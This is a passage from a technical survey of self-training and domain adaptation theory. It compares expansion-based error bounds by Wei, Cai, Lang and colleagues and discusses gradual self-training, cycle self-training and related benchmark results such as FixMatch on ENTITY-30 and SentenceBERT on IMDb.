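where Δ_max is an upper limit on the average step. The minimum is at T = (1/(2(1 + Δ_max√n)))^(2/3), which is below 1 for all values of n and Δ_max. The chain must still reach the target, which takes at least W_p(source, target)/Δ_max steps. With these constants, then, the formula recommends the fewest steps that the limit allows.

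If the path length is fixed, raising the constant on the last term from 1 to about 63 moves the minimum to ten steps. The hidden logarithmic factors could be that large for a deep network, so the theorem is compatible with a moderately large optimal number of steps but does not determine that number.

The experiments show the trade-off more clearly. Wang and colleagues varied the number of steps, T, on rotated MNIST, colour-shifted MNIST, Portraits and a forest-cover dataset, with three sample sizes per domain and 20 runs of each setting. Target error first fell and then rose as they added steps. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) suggests choosing T by validating on target examples with confident pseudo-labels. This needs no target labels, but it would favour the wrong T if those confident pseudo-labels were wrong.

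### How the loss and the distance matter

The multiplicative bound depends on the ramp loss. The more common hinge loss, max(1 − m, 0), has no upper limit, so a few mislabelled examples far from the boundary can outweigh all the others. Kumar and colleagues construct domains where a chain using the hinge loss starts with an arbitrarily low loss and misclassifies every example two steps later. They add that the hinge loss tends to work better in practice because it is easier to optimise. The additive theorem assumes bounded inputs, so it allows both losses.

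The choice of distance determines which paths count as gradual. Kumar and colleagues tested a second path between the same source and target digits. At each step, they replaced another twentieth of the unrotated images with fully rotated ones, rather than rotating all the images a little further. Gradual self-training then reached 33.5% accuracy, compared with 33.0% for direct self-training and 87.9% for gradual self-training along the path of real rotations.

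Under the Wasserstein-infinity distance, every step of this replacement path is large, because some images must turn by about 55 degrees. Under W₁, each step covers a twentieth of the distance from source to target, so the path is as short as possible. With p = 1, the additive bound is therefore at least as favorable for the useless path as for the rotations. With p = 2, the replacement path can be up to 4.5 times as long as the direct distance. The value of keeping the path short thus depends on which distance is used to measure it, and here the stricter Wasserstein-infinity distance agrees with the experiment.

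### Bounds that stop growing

Each of these bounds has the form

new loss ≤ a · old loss + b

The error grows exponentially in the multiplicative bound, where a is at least 2, and linearly in the additive bound, where a is 1. If a is below 1, the error levels off, as in repeated rounds on a fixed distribution. Saberi, Najafi and colleagues (2024) give conditions under which it levels off in *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Their method assumes that all domains belong to a known family of distributions, and trains each student for the worst member of that family near the current pseudo-labelled data.

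Let g(η) be an upper bound on the worst-case loss that the best classifier can achieve over members of the family within distance η. Each step turns a bound u on the teacher's loss into a bound g(2λu + η) on the student's, where λ is the weight the distance gives to changing a label. If g(η) ≤ η/(3λ) + α for some constant α, then the factor a multiplying the previous loss bound is 2/3, and the loss never exceeds 3α + η/λ, however long the chain.

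For two Gaussian classes with standard deviation σ and centres at least L from the midpoint, the error bound is exp(−L²/18σ²) at every step for shifts of up to L/3. Saberi and colleagues describe this bound as close to the best possible error. But when the centres are 9.2 standard deviations apart, the bound is 31%, while the best possible error is about 0.0002%. They say a more sophisticated analysis could close the gap. The result is also for their own training method, so it doesn't show that errors level off in ordinary self-training.

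*ADAPT* (2025) still uses the multiplicative bound, applying it to malware detection, where programs change over time. This application requires the share of malware to stay constant, which may not happen in practice.

### Constructing the missing domains

Much recent work deals with cases where real intermediate data are missing. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation*, note that such data are often unavailable or ineffective, and generate intermediate samples instead. The earlier method of He and colleagues pairs source examples with target examples so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. It then places artificial examples at equal intervals on the line between each pair, in the feature space of a neural network, and runs gradual self-training through them. They tested it with and without real intermediate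 domains, adding four artificial domains to each gap. Target accuracy in per cent was:

| Dataset | No real domains | Artificial only | Four real domains | Four real plus artificial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 50.3 | 47.5 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Colour-shifted MNIST | 40.5 | 79.1 | 77.4 | 91.3 |
| Portraits | 73.3 | 74.2 | 82.0 | 81.8 |
| Forest cover | 63.0 | 66.5 | 67.7 | 69.4 |

Artificial domains nearly doubled accuracy on colour-shifted MNIST, where the shift adds a constant to every pixel and so follows a straight line exactly. Rotation doesn't fit a straight line well, and on rotated MNIST artificial domains helped only when real domains had already divided the rotation into smaller parts. Even one intermediate domain can help. In *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026), a single domain between upright digits and digits rotated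 by 60 degrees worked best at around 30 degrees, but its exact position mattered less than having one.

Generated domains also depend on He and colleagues' assumption that there is a feature space in which the same features imply the same class probabilities in every domain. The Gaussian classes that change places violate this assumption in the original inputs. Their source and target inputs have the same distribution, so the shortest path between them has length zero and every generated domain is a copy of the source. The final student would keep the source labels and misclassify nearly every target example, whereas the real intermediate domains would have led it to the correct labels.

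## Requiring consistency and using the teacher only to choose labels

Using a chain of domains avoids applying the first teacher directly to the target, but it needs intermediate data. Another option is to strictly require consistency instead of making it one term in the objective. If expansion holds, this requirement and the unlabelled data almost determine which examples belong together, so the teacher only has to choose the label for each group.

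### Recovering the classes without labels

Wei and colleagues prove a version of this for a classifier trained with no labels at all. They look for the most consistent classifier that still uses every label reasonably often:

minimise R(S) subject to P[S(x) = k] > max{2/(c − 1), 2} · R(S) for every label k

The constraint rules out the perfectly consistent classifier that gives every example the same label.

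The theorem assumes (1/2, c)-expansion for some c above 1, so sets of up to half a class must grow, though they may grow slowly. The smallest class must also have a share above max{2/(c − 1), 2} · μ, which ensures that the true labelling meets the constraint. Any classifier that solves the problem then has an error of at most

max{c/(c − 1), 2} · μ

after the best possible renaming of its labels. The renaming is unavoidable, because a classifier that swaps "cat" and "dog" throughout is exactly as consistent as the correct one. In the running example, sets of half a class grow by a factor of about 2 at the triple radius, so the bound is 2μ, or 0.2%.

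Consistent neighbours have the same label, so if a neighbour of a consistent example has a different label, that neighbour must be inconsistent. Suppose some label covered at most half of every class. By expansion, the consistent examples with that label would have more inconsistent neighbours than is possible given R(S). Each label must therefore cover more than half of some class. Two labels can't both do this in the same class, and there are as many labels as classes, so labels and classes match one to one. The consistent examples without their class's majority label make up at most half of each class, so by expansion they have inconsistent neighbours too. This limits their share to max{1/(c − 1), 1} · R(S), and adding the inconsistent examples gives the bound.

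With two classes, there are two ways to assign the labels. Suppose the teacher in the running example had an error of 45%. It would disagree with the correct assignment on at most 45.2% of the examples and with the reversed assignment on at least 54.8%. Choosing the assignment that disagrees less with the teacher therefore leaves an error of at most 0.2%, the same bound as for a teacher with 16% error.

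This argument covers a single distribution in which every class expands as a whole. It fails for the cats if woodcuts of cats have no neighbours in other styles, and it does not include a labelled source domain. Cai and colleagues remove both restrictions.

### Groups that span both domains

Cai and colleagues divide the data into groups that can be much smaller than classes. Each group has a source part and a target part with the same true class, such as photos of horses and drawings of horses. In their own example, a group pairs poodles eating dog food in the source with Labradors eating meat in the target.

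Neighbourhoods must connect the source and target. The two count equally within each group, and for some c above 1, every set of up to half the group must have a neighbourhood within the group that is at least c times as large or covers the whole group. The photographed horses are half of their group, so their neighbourhood must include some drawn horses. If c is 1.5, it must include at least half of the drawn horses, and if c is 2, all of them. If c is 1.1, a tenth is enough, because those drawings have other drawings as neighbours.

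The teacher must be informative on the source part of every group. Its margin γ is the smallest difference, over all groups, between how often it predicts the true class and how often it predicts the most frequently predicted wrong class. With two classes and the same error e in every group, γ is 1 − 2e. With more classes, the margin can be positive even if most of the teacher's labels are wrong. For example, if there are ten classes and the teacher predicts the true class 28% of the time and each of the others 8% of the time, its error is 72% and its margin is 0.2.

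The bound also depends on two other quantities. The first is r, which is a ratio here, not a radius. No group's share of the target may exceed r times its share of the source. Cai and colleagues describe a vehicle class that is half cars and half motorcycles in the source, but 10% cars and 90% motorcycles in the target. If vehicles are equally common in both domains, r is 1.8. The second is the separation error μ, now measured on an equal mixture of source and target.

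The student solves this problem:

minimise P_source[S(x) ≠ T(x)] subject to R(S) ≤ μ

So the student matches the teacher as closely as it can on the source, among all classifiers that are at least as consistent as the limit requires across both domains. The resulting theorem bounds its target error:

Err(S) ≤ max{(c + 1)/(c − 1), 3} · 8rμ/γ

Neither the problem nor the bound uses the teacher's target labels. If the researcher replaced her teacher's label for every drawing with a random one, the solution would be the same. Suppose there are two classes, the teacher mislabels 3% of the photographs in every group, and r = 1, μ = 0.001 and c = 2. The student then mislabels at most 2.6% of the drawings, whether the teacher mislabels 40% or all of them. By contrast, the theorem on fitting pseudo-labels gives no guarantee for a teacher with a 40% error on the target.

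The two-truths argument still applies, but the assumptions now exclude most of the pairs of truths it could use. Two truths that agree on all photographs and differ on the drawn horses can't both be consistent, because at least one of them assigns different classes to neighbouring photographed and drawn horses. The bound grows as the connection weakens. In the same example, it rises from 2.6% to 4.3% for c = 1.5 and to 18% for c = 1.1.

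### How the proof uses the teacher

The proof has three lemmas, and the teacher plays no part in the first. In each group, take the label that the student gives to the largest number of consistent examples, and call all examples with any other label the minority. The first lemma limits the minority's share of the mixture to

C = max{(c + 1)/(c − 1), 3} · μ

The reasoning is the same as in the theorem without labels. One can divide the minority's consistent examples into two sets that each fill at most half of any group. Each set expands into inconsistent examples, so its share is at most max{1/(c − 1), 1} · μ. Adding the bounds for both sets to the bound of μ on the share of inconsistent examples gives C. The student therefore gives nearly all examples in a group the same label, across both domains, but that label could be wrong.

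The second lemma uses the teacher to limit how often that happens. The true labelling meets the consistency limit and disagrees with the teacher on exactly the teacher's source error. Since the student minimises disagreement, its own can't be higher. A student that gives a whole group one label can't disagree with the teacher less than the true label does, because the teacher predicts the true class more often than any other. Only minority examples can reduce the disagreement further, and they make up at most 2C of the source. (Their share of the source can be twice their share of the mixture.)

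In some groups, the student's disagreement may exceed the teacher's error by more than γ/2. The reduction elsewhere is at most 2C and must offset this excess, so these groups hold at most 2C/(γ/2) = 4C/γ of the source.

The third lemma converts this into a bound on the target error. Some groups outside that set may also have the wrong majority label. Labelling the whole source part of such a group wrongly would raise the disagreement by at least γ, but it rose by at most γ/2. At least γ/2 of the source part must therefore belong to the minority, so these groups also hold at most 4C/γ of the source. Counting every target example in a group with the wrong majority label as an error, and allowing for the ratio r, gives a bound of 8rC/γ. In the remaining groups only minority examples are errors, and Cai and colleagues show that the same bound holds when these are included.

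The margin γ appears in the bound only because of groups that the student names incorrectly. If the student names every group correctly, all of its errors are minority examples, and their share doesn't depend on γ.

### Choosing groups and connecting domains

Groups also make isolated styles easier to handle, because a style such as the cat woodcuts can form its own group. Expansion then has to hold only among the woodcuts, and the teacher must label more of them "cat" than "fox" or any other class. The majority vote described earlier for repeated self-training has the same requirement. A teacher that labels 60% of the woodcuts as foxes has a margin of −0.2 on them, so the theorem doesn't apply.

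Another version of the theorem exempts small sets from expansion instead. It requires growth only from sets with a share of at least q, and its bound is

(2 · max{q, μ} + μ) · 8r/γ

(The printed theorem has an extra factor of μ, but neither the lemmas nor the finite-sample version supports it.) The exemption loosens the bound substantially. For a single domain the 8 becomes a 4, so with the running example's teacher and q = 0.02, the bound is 24%, above the teacher's error of 16%. It is better to treat a known isolated style as a separate group, as long as the teacher has a positive margin on it.

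Cai and colleagues also allow a larger pool of unlabelled data to connect the domains. Suppose no drawing is a neighbour of any photograph, but paintings connect the two. The researcher can then require consistency on a pool of photographs, paintings and drawings, and expansion only has to hold in the pool. If no set of examples is more than κ times as common in the source or the target as in the pool, the bound becomes

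Err(S) ≤ max{(c + 1)/(c − 1), 3} · 4κrμ/γ

An equal mixture of the two domains has κ = 2, which gives the original theorem. An equal mixture of photographs, paintings and drawings has κ = 3, so including the paintings multiplies the bound by 1.5 if μ and c stay the same.

Unlike gradual self-training, this method needs no order among the paintings. Kumar and colleagues' pooled method also ignored the order, and it did far worse than the ordered chain on rotating digits. The pooled method had no consistency constraint, so its result doesn't contradict the theorem, but it suggests that ordinary training can't easily replace the constraint.

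### The three bounds compared

For semi-supervised learning, source and target are the same distribution, so κ = r = 1. At the triple radius, the two Gaussian classes satisfy (1/2, c)-expansion with c about 2, and the bound is about

12μ/γ

With μ = 0.001 and a teacher error of 0.16, the margin γ is 0.68 and the bound is 0.018. Fitting the same teacher's labels gives a bound of 0.0664 after one round and a limit of 0.004 over many rounds. With a teacher error of 0.45, γ is only 0.10 and the bound is 0.12. Neither result on fitting covers this teacher, because both require the teacher to mislabel less than a third of each class.

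The table extends the comparison to other teachers with the same error in both classes. Its fitting bounds use the expansion factor that the Gaussian formula gives for each teacher's error, and keep that factor fixed over many rounds.

| Teacher error | Margin γ | Consistency required | Fitting, one round | Fitting, many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 0.90 | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
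| 16% | 0.68 | 1.8% | 6.6% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.50 | 2.4% | 17.2% | 0.8% |
| 45% | 0.10 | 12% | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Requiring consistency is most useful with poor teachers. For a teacher with 5% error, one round of fitting already has a smaller error bound than requiring consistency does, and for a teacher with 1% error, the consistency bound of 1.2% doesn't guarantee any improvement. Many rounds of fitting have the smallest bound wherever they apply, but each round must come close to minimizing its objective.

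Cai and colleagues correctly emphasise that their bound tends to zero as μ does, whatever the teacher's error, as long as γ is positive. But at a fixed μ the teacher still matters, because the bound is proportional to 1/γ. Reducing the teacher's error from 45% to 16% lowers the bound by a factor of almost seven.

In the running example, however, this dependence comes from a loose bound. Each class is a single group with half of the data, so giving one class the wrong name would cause an error of nearly 50%. The theorem limits the error to 12% even for the worst teacher in the table, so the student must name both classes correctly. The only remaining errors are on minority examples, whose share is at most 3μ, or 0.3%.

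The factor 1/γ matters when there are many small groups. If the data consisted of a hundred equal groups, a bound of 12% would allow the student to mislabel about twelve of them. A minimiser might do this because giving a small group its neighbours' label uses less of the permitted inconsistency. It can use the rest to copy the teacher's mistakes in other groups, which increases its agreement with the teacher. The smaller the margin, the less agreement it loses by mislabelling a group.

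### Setting the limit and solving the problem

The researcher can't measure μ without labelled drawings, so she has to guess the consistency limit. If she sets it below the true labelling's consistency loss, the true labelling violates the constraint. If she sets it to a value ν above μ, the proof still works with ν in place of μ. In the running example, a limit of 0.01 raises the bound from 1.8% to about 18%, which is above the teacher's error.

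Incomplete training has a similar effect. Suppose the student meets the consistency limit, but its source disagreement is δ higher than that of the true labelling. If we carry this excess through the proof, the bound grows by 2rδ/γ. For δ = 0.01 and r = 1, the increase is 2.9 percentage points with the 16% teacher and 20 points with the 45% teacher.

The finite-sample theorem also divides the sampling error by γ. Cai and colleagues use the same layer-by-layer margins as Wei and colleagues, and assume that some network represents the true labelling with a large margin. The main sampling terms shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples from each domain, so halving γ requires about four times as much data to keep these terms the same. With two classes and equal errors, γ equals 1 − 2e, so the amount of data needed grows as 1/(1 − 2e)². Angluin and Laird found the same rate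 for randomly flipped labels. A poor teacher used only to choose labels therefore requires about as much extra data as random label noise does, although its mistakes may be systematic.

### Tests on new subpopulations

Cai and colleagues test the approach on ENTITY-30, a dataset made from ImageNet photographs. It has 30 broad classes, such as insects, each with eight subclasses, such as flies and leafhoppers. Half of each class's subclasses go to the source and the other half to the target, so the student has to recognise kinds of insect for which it has no labels. There are about 157,000 labelled source images and 150,000 unlabelled target images.

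Instead of solving the constrained problem, they use FixMatch, a popular semi-supervised method. FixMatch takes the model's confident prediction on a lightly altered image as a pseudo-label, and trains the model to give the same answer on a heavily altered copy. The comparison methods, DANN and MDD, train the network to give source and target images similar features. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs:

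| Method | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 91.91 | 56.73 |
| DANN | 92.81 | 61.03 |
| MDD | 92.67 | 63.95 |
| FixMatch | 90.87 | 72.60 |

FixMatch gains 15.9 points over training on the source alone and 8.7 points over MDD. Cai and colleagues regard this as partial verification of their theory. Consistency training clearly helps here, but the experiment can't show that the constraint causes the gain.

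FixMatch also fits pseudo-labels on the target, which the constrained problem never does. The initial model is already right on 56.73% of the target, with 30 classes, so the experiment doesn't test a teacher that is useless there, which is the case the theorem's central claim is about.

All four methods also start from SwAV, a network that learned its features from unlabelled ImageNet images. SwAV's training groups similar images into clusters and makes altered copies of an image fall into the same cluster, so it already provides some of the connection and consistency that the theorem requires. Cai and colleagues chose it for this reason, arguing that the source and target parts need a good feature space to be neighbours. These shared features can't by themselves explain the differences in the table, but the experiment doesn't show how well FixMatch would do without them.

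Another part of the gain comes from distribution alignment, an addition to FixMatch that pushes the predicted class proportions on unlabelled data towards those of the labelled data. Without it, FixMatch's accuracy is 68.5%, and its lead over MDD is roughly halved. In ENTITY-30, the labelled and unlabelled data have nearly the same class proportions because of how the benchmark divides its subclasses. The proportions would not be guaranteed to match between a set of photographs and a set of drawings. Cai and colleagues also chose the weight of FixMatch's consistency loss from three values, but ran DANN and MDD with default settings.

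They also trained with MDD and then FixMatch on two older benchmarks whose domains differ mainly in style. Average accuracy rose from 89.16% to 89.84% on Office-31, which has three sources of office images, and from 68.0% to 69.6% on Office-Home, which has four styles. The Office-Home gains reach 3.2 points on two tasks with clip art as the source. When clip art is the target, the changes are +0.2, 0.0 and −0.2 points. One possible reason is that clip art remains poorly connected to the other styles even after MDD, but the experiment doesn't measure this.

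### Removing the pseudo-labels

The ablation in which Wei and colleagues removed the target pseudo-labels comes closer to the constrained problem. With only source labels and penalties for uncertain and inconsistent target predictions, the student was less accurate than the source-only model on five of six tasks. Accuracy fell from 57.3% to 28.9% on MNIST to MNIST-M, and from 77.8% to 42.8% on synthetic to real traffic signs. It fell by only two to three points on SVHN to MNIST and on synthetic digits to SVHN.

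This is weaker evidence against using the teacher only on the source than it first appears, because the premises of Cai and colleagues' theorem probably fail in this experiment. The consistency penalty covers only small perturbations of target images and their hidden-layer features, and no small perturbation turns a handwritten digit into a photograph of a house number. Nothing then connects a cluster of target images to the source images of the same digit. Penalising uncertainty makes the student label the cluster confidently, but that label can easily be wrong. Target pseudo-labels would have given the student at least weak evidence about the correct label.

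Two observations fit this explanation. First, the only task that improved was STL-10 to CIFAR-10, and both datasets contain ordinary photographs of objects. Second, Shu and colleagues had earlier obtained strong results on these benchmarks with similar penalties for uncertainty and inconsistency. Their method also trained the features to make the domains hard to tell apart, which could supply the missing connection. Wei and colleagues attribute their ablation's poor results to omitting this training.

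The ablation and the FixMatch results therefore don't show whether the constraint works on its own. Neither paper reports a direct test, which would start from features that connect the domains, enforce consistency across both, and use the teacher's labels only on the source.

### Checking pseudo-labels against the source

Liu, Wang and Long (2021), in *Cycle Self-Training for Domain Adaptation*, also avoid relying on the teacher's accuracy on the target domain, but they keep the target pseudo-labels. They test whether a student trained on those labels can classify the source data, which has correct labels.

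The teacher and student are two linear classifiers that use features from the same network. In each cycle, the teacher labels the target data and the student learns from these labels alone. Training then adjusts the shared features so that both classifiers do well on the labelled source data. If the teacher labels drawn horses as donkeys, a student trained on those labels will probably misclassify photographed horses in the source data. These errors raise the source loss, so training moves the features towards ones that give more useful pseudo-labels.

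Their main theorem assumes that class proportions are the same in both domains and that each class expands across the mixture of the two. A set with a share between q and a half must gain neighbours worth more than ε or its own share, whichever is smaller. Then

Err(T) ≤ Err_source(S) + Disagreement + 2q + R(S)/min{ε, q}

where Err_source(S) is the student's error on the source, and the disagreement is between teacher and student on the target. If the student is consistent across connected domains, its mistakes can't be confined to the target, so a low source error implies a low target error. The disagreement term carries this conclusion over to the teacher.

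The bound has no term for the teacher's target accuracy because it bounds that accuracy. It doesn't guarantee a good result from a bad teacher, because if the teacher is wrong on 40% of the target, the right-hand side must be at least 0.4, and training has to change the teacher before the bound can fall. The first two terms are easy to estimate, since one needs only source labels and the other only unlabelled target data. Anyone willing to assume values for q and ε can therefore use the theorem to check the teacher.

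When the consistency loss is small, this bound is much weaker numerically than the bound of Cai and colleagues. If R(S) is 0.001, the last two terms add up to at least 8.9 percentage points, even with the most favourable q. These terms shrink only with the square root of the consistency loss, while Cai and colleagues' bound shrinks in direct proportion to μ.

Liu and colleagues also construct a case where the cycle helps. The label is y = x₁² − x₂², and each coordinate is −1, 0 or 1. On the source, every further coordinate equals x₂ up to sign, so x₁² − x₃² fits the labels as well as the true rule. On the target, the further coordinates match x₁ instead, so the alternative rule always gives 0, which is wrong half of the time.

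Ordinary self-training randomly picks one of the rules that fit the source and then reproduces its predictions. With eleven coordinates, it fails with probability at least 90%. The cycle detects the mistake because the student with the smallest weights that fits a target labelled entirely 0 predicts 0 everywhere, which is wrong on 18% of the source. Liu and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true rule with high probability, given enough target data.

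The cycle favours target labels from which a student can learn the source task, so its success also depends on the correct labels having this property. If the target labels really were all 0, the source data and the unlabelled target data would not change, so the method would still choose x₁² − x₂². By the two-truths argument, it would then be wrong on half of the target.

Experiments on VisDA-2017, which has synthetic source images and real target photographs in 12 categories, show why pseudo-labels need such a check. Liu and colleagues compared each class's share of the pseudo-labels with its true share. If 10% of the images are buses and only 2% have the label "bus", at least 8% of the labels must be wrong. Across all classes, the minimum error calculated this way stayed at 26% throughout standard self-training. Selecting labels by confidence was also less reliable under domain shift.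 The area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect selection and 0.5 for chance, fell from 0.89 to 0.78.

With a ResNet-50 network, target accuracy in per cent was:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FixMatch | 64.9 |
| Cycle without the uncertainty penalty | 70.1 |
| FixMatch with the uncertainty penalty | 73.4 |
| MDD | 74.6 |
| MDD and FixMatch combined | 75.5 |
| Full cycle method | 77.5 |

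The uncertainty penalty is a form of entropy that pushes the model less strongly toward complete confidence, which leaves more room to correct wrong labels. Adding it to FixMatch gains 8.5 points, more than the 5.2 points from the cycle alone. The full method has the best result, but the cycle without the penalty is less accurate than MDD.

FixMatch is 9.7 points behind MDD here, but it was 8.7 points ahead on ENTITY-30. Both ENTITY-30 domains contain photographs, while VisDA-2017 has rendered images in one domain and photographs in the other. The training also differed. Cai and colleagues started from SwAV features and aligned the class proportions on ENTITY-30, while Liu and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet labels for VisDA-2017. The reversal would be expected if consistency training needs domains that are already connected, but the differences in training could also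 explain it.

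## Expansion bounds for a strong student of a weak teacher

Many teachers label only part of the data. A keyword rule gives no answer when none of its keywords appears, and researchers often discard a language model's less confident answers. If every example without a pseudo-label counts as a teacher mistake, Wei and colleagues' theorem needs a teacher that labels more than two thirds of each class. Lang and colleagues prove separate bounds for examples with and without pseudo-labels, and set no minimum on how many examples the teacher labels.

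Each bound applies to a single true class. Within that class, let G be the set of examples that the teacher labels correctly, W the set it labels wrongly and U the set it leaves unlabelled. The examples in G and W are called covered. The teacher error α is the share of covered examples that lie in W, and it must be below one half. A student that is right on examples in W achieves pseudo-label correction, and one that is right on examples in U achieves coverage expansion.

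Fu and colleagues' earlier bound for this kind of teacher accounts for neither effect. In a simple case with two equally common classes, it limits the student's error on covered examples to 4α(1 − α), which is larger than α when α is below 3/4. It also counts every uncovered example as an error, although random guessing would get half of them right.

### Expansion from one set into another

Lang and colleagues measure expansion between two sets, A and B. The factor c applies if every part V of B that holds more than a share q of B satisfies

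P(N(V) | A) > c · P(V | B)

Here P(· | A) is a share of A. Each side is relative to its own set, so c can't usefully exceed 1.

Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 negative film reviews, 890 correctly (G) and 110 wrongly (W). Let V be half of G, or 445 reviews, and suppose their neighbours include 44 reviews from W. Those 44 are 40% of W, and V is 50% of G, so the expansion factor is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, even though 44 is only about a tenth of 445. A student that labels V correctly and gives neighbours the same label then corrects 40% of the teacher's mistakes.

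The theorems require expansion only of sets that some available student could produce, such as the part of G where that student is both correct and consistent. The expansion condition therefore depends on the student's representation as well as the data.

### Two students of the same rule

The sentiment rule that looks only for "incredible" and "horrible" shows how much the representation matters. Lang and colleagues applied it to the IMDb dataset, which has 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, half of them positive. The rule compares how often the two words occur and gives no label if the counts are equal, so it covers only 6% of the reviews.

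They trained two linear classifiers on its labels. One used word counts, and the other used SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns a text into a vector of features. Both representations allow a good classifier, since with correct labels the two students reached 84.9% and 89.4% accuracy on the test set. With the rule's labels, their accuracy in per cent was:

| Model | Covered, negative | Covered, positive | Uncovered, negative | Uncovered, positive |
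|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-word rule | 89.5 | 67.1 | no label | no label |
| Word counts | 89.5 | 67.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| SentenceBERT | 95.5 | 69.1 | 85.8 | 74.9 |

The word-count student copied the rule and labeled every uncovered review negative, for an overall accuracy of 50.1%, while the SentenceBERT student reached 81.8%. Unlike word counts, SentenceBERT mixes each keyword with the rest of the text, so a complaint about an "incredible" waste of time probably ends up near other complaints. A linear boundary then can't easily follow the rule on such reviews without making mistakes on similar ones.

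### The bound for covered examples

Let E be the student's error on the covered examples of one class and D its disagreement with the teacher there. Call the student consistent at an example if it gives the example and all its neighbours the same label, and let R be the share of covered examples where it is not. Suppose that the student's correct and consistent answers in G expand into W with factor c, and that it disagrees with the teacher or is inconsistent on at most a share 1 − q − α. Theorem B.1, in the paper's appendix, then gives

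E ≤ [D − (2c′ − 1)α + 2c′αR] / (1 − 2c′α), where c′ = c/(1 − α + cα)

The main text has a simpler and looser version, Theorem 4.1:

E ≤ D + (1 − 3c/2)α + 2α/(1 − 2α) · R

This version requires q < 3(1 − 2α)/4 and limits the share of disagreement or inconsistency to (1 − α + 3cα)/4. The triangle inequality gives a bound of D + α, so expansion reduces the weight on the teacher's error from 1 to 1 − 3c/2, which is negative when c > 2/3.

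The proof is short for a student that is consistent everywhere (R = 0). Let m be the share of G that the student gets wrong, and k the share of W that it corrects. The student is right on a share 1 − m of G, and the limit on disagreement ensures that this set is large enough to expand. Its neighbours make up at least c(1 − m) of W. They belong to the same class and get the same label from the student, so the student is right about them too:

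k ≥ c(1 − m)

The student's accuracy on the covered examples is αk + (1 − α)(1 − m). Since 1 − m is at most k/c, this accuracy is at most k/c′, and therefore k ≥ c′(1 − E).

The student disagrees with the teacher on every correction and on every new mistake, so D is at least αk + (1 − α)m. Its error is α(1 − k) + (1 − α)m. Subtracting one from the other gives

E ≤ D + α − 2αk

Replacing k by c′(1 − E) and solving for E yields Theorem B.1 with R = 0.

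If c is 1, then c′ is also 1 and the bound becomes (D − α)/(1 − 2α), the same expression we get by solving the identity for random label noise for the student's error. With full expansion, a consistent student therefore has the same guarantee against systematic mistakes as against random ones. Co-training with independent views has c = 1. There, two web pages count as neighbours if they have the same text, so a student that reads only the text is automatically consistent.

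The next table assumes a teacher error of 16%. In the middle column, the student corrects a share c of the teacher's mistakes and makes no new ones. In the last column, the student disagrees with the teacher on 16% of the examples, as the true labels do.

| Expansion factor c | Bound with no new mistakes | Bound with 16% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 3.2% | 7.6% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 14.5% |
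| 0.4 | 9.6% | 20.8% |

The middle column is (1 − c)α, the lowest bound a fully consistent student can have. In the last column, the bound is below the teacher's error only if c is above about 0.55.

Since the bound treats each class separately, the researcher can't calculate it from unlabelled drawings. To find D for horses, she would have to know which drawings show horses.

### How the premises differ from earlier ones

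Wei and colleagues require the teacher's mistakes to have enough correctly labelled neighbours, whereas Theorem B.1 requires the student's correct answers to have neighbours among the teacher's mistakes. Suppose the teacher mislabels 16% of the cats, including all the isolated woodcuts, which are 10% of the cats. The neighbours of G can then include at most 6/16 of W, so c is at most 0.375. If c is 0.375 and the student corrects the other 6% of cats without making new mistakes, the bound is exactly 10%, the share of woodcuts. The isolated group ruled the theorem out under the original definition of expansion, but here it only lowers c.

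The new condition can also give a much smaller bound. For the two Gaussian classes, with a teacher error of 16% and neighbours within two standard deviations of each other, the isoperimetric formula gives c = 0.99 for sets that hold more than two thirds of G. The true labelling disagrees with the teacher on 16% of the examples and is inconsistent on about 0.5%. For a student with these values, Theorem B.1 gives a bound of 0.6%. Wei and colleagues' lemma gives 6.64% for a student whose disagreement and consistency loss match those of the true labelling at the triple radius. Much of the difference arises because the new theorem uses only the expansion of the large set where the student is right, while the earlier proof has to limit each small set of mistakes that student and teacher might share.

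The three theorems compare as follows:

| | Wei and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Mislabels under a third of each class | Predicts the true class most often in every source group | Mislabels under half of the covered examples in each class |
| Examples without a pseudo-label | Count as mistakes | The whole target may lack them | Have their own bound |
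| Sets that must expand | Every small set within a class | Sets of up to half a group | Large enough sets that some student can produce |
| Student | Minimises a weighted objective | Minimises disagreement under a consistency limit | Any student that fits the labels well enough |

Wei and colleagues' objective includes c, so training with it requires choosing a value for c first. In Theorem B.1, c appears only in the bound. However, the theorem doesn't provide a way to find a student with low disagreement and high consistency, and Lang and colleagues propose no new training method.

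### The bound for uncovered examples

Coverage expansion needs links from U to the covered examples. Theorem 4.2 assumes that the student's consistent mistakes in U expand into G, and that its consistent correct answers in U expand into W, both with factor c. Let R_U be the share of U on which the student is inconsistent. If D + R_U is below c(1 − q − α), the student's error on U satisfies

E_U ≤ (1 + α/(1 − 2α)) · R_U + max{q, (D − cα)/(c(1 − 2α))}

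For a fully consistent student, the main term follows from counting disagreements. The student's mistakes in U have neighbours in at least a share c · E_U of G. It is wrong about those neighbours while the teacher is right. Its correct answers in U have neighbours in at least c(1 − E_U) of W, where the student is right and the teacher wrong. Student and teacher disagree in both places, so

D ≥ (1 − α) · c · E_U + α · c · (1 − E_U)

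Solving for E_U gives (D − cα)/(c(1 − 2α)). If c is 1, this is again the formula for random noise.

The proof needs links to the teacher's mistakes to show that even an accurate student must disagree with the teacher somewhere, so part of the disagreement D is harmless. Without these links, the bound is D/(c(1 − α)). With D = 0.2, α = 0.16 and c = 0.9, the bound is 9% under the two-way condition and 26% under the one-way condition.

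### Consistency on average

The theorems so far require consistency with every neighbour. Neural networks often don't meet this requirement, because an adversary can find a small change that flips the prediction for almost any input. R would then be close to 1 and the bounds would be useless. The theorems of Wei and colleagues and of Cai and colleagues have the same weakness. Yet students often improve on their teachers without adversarial training.

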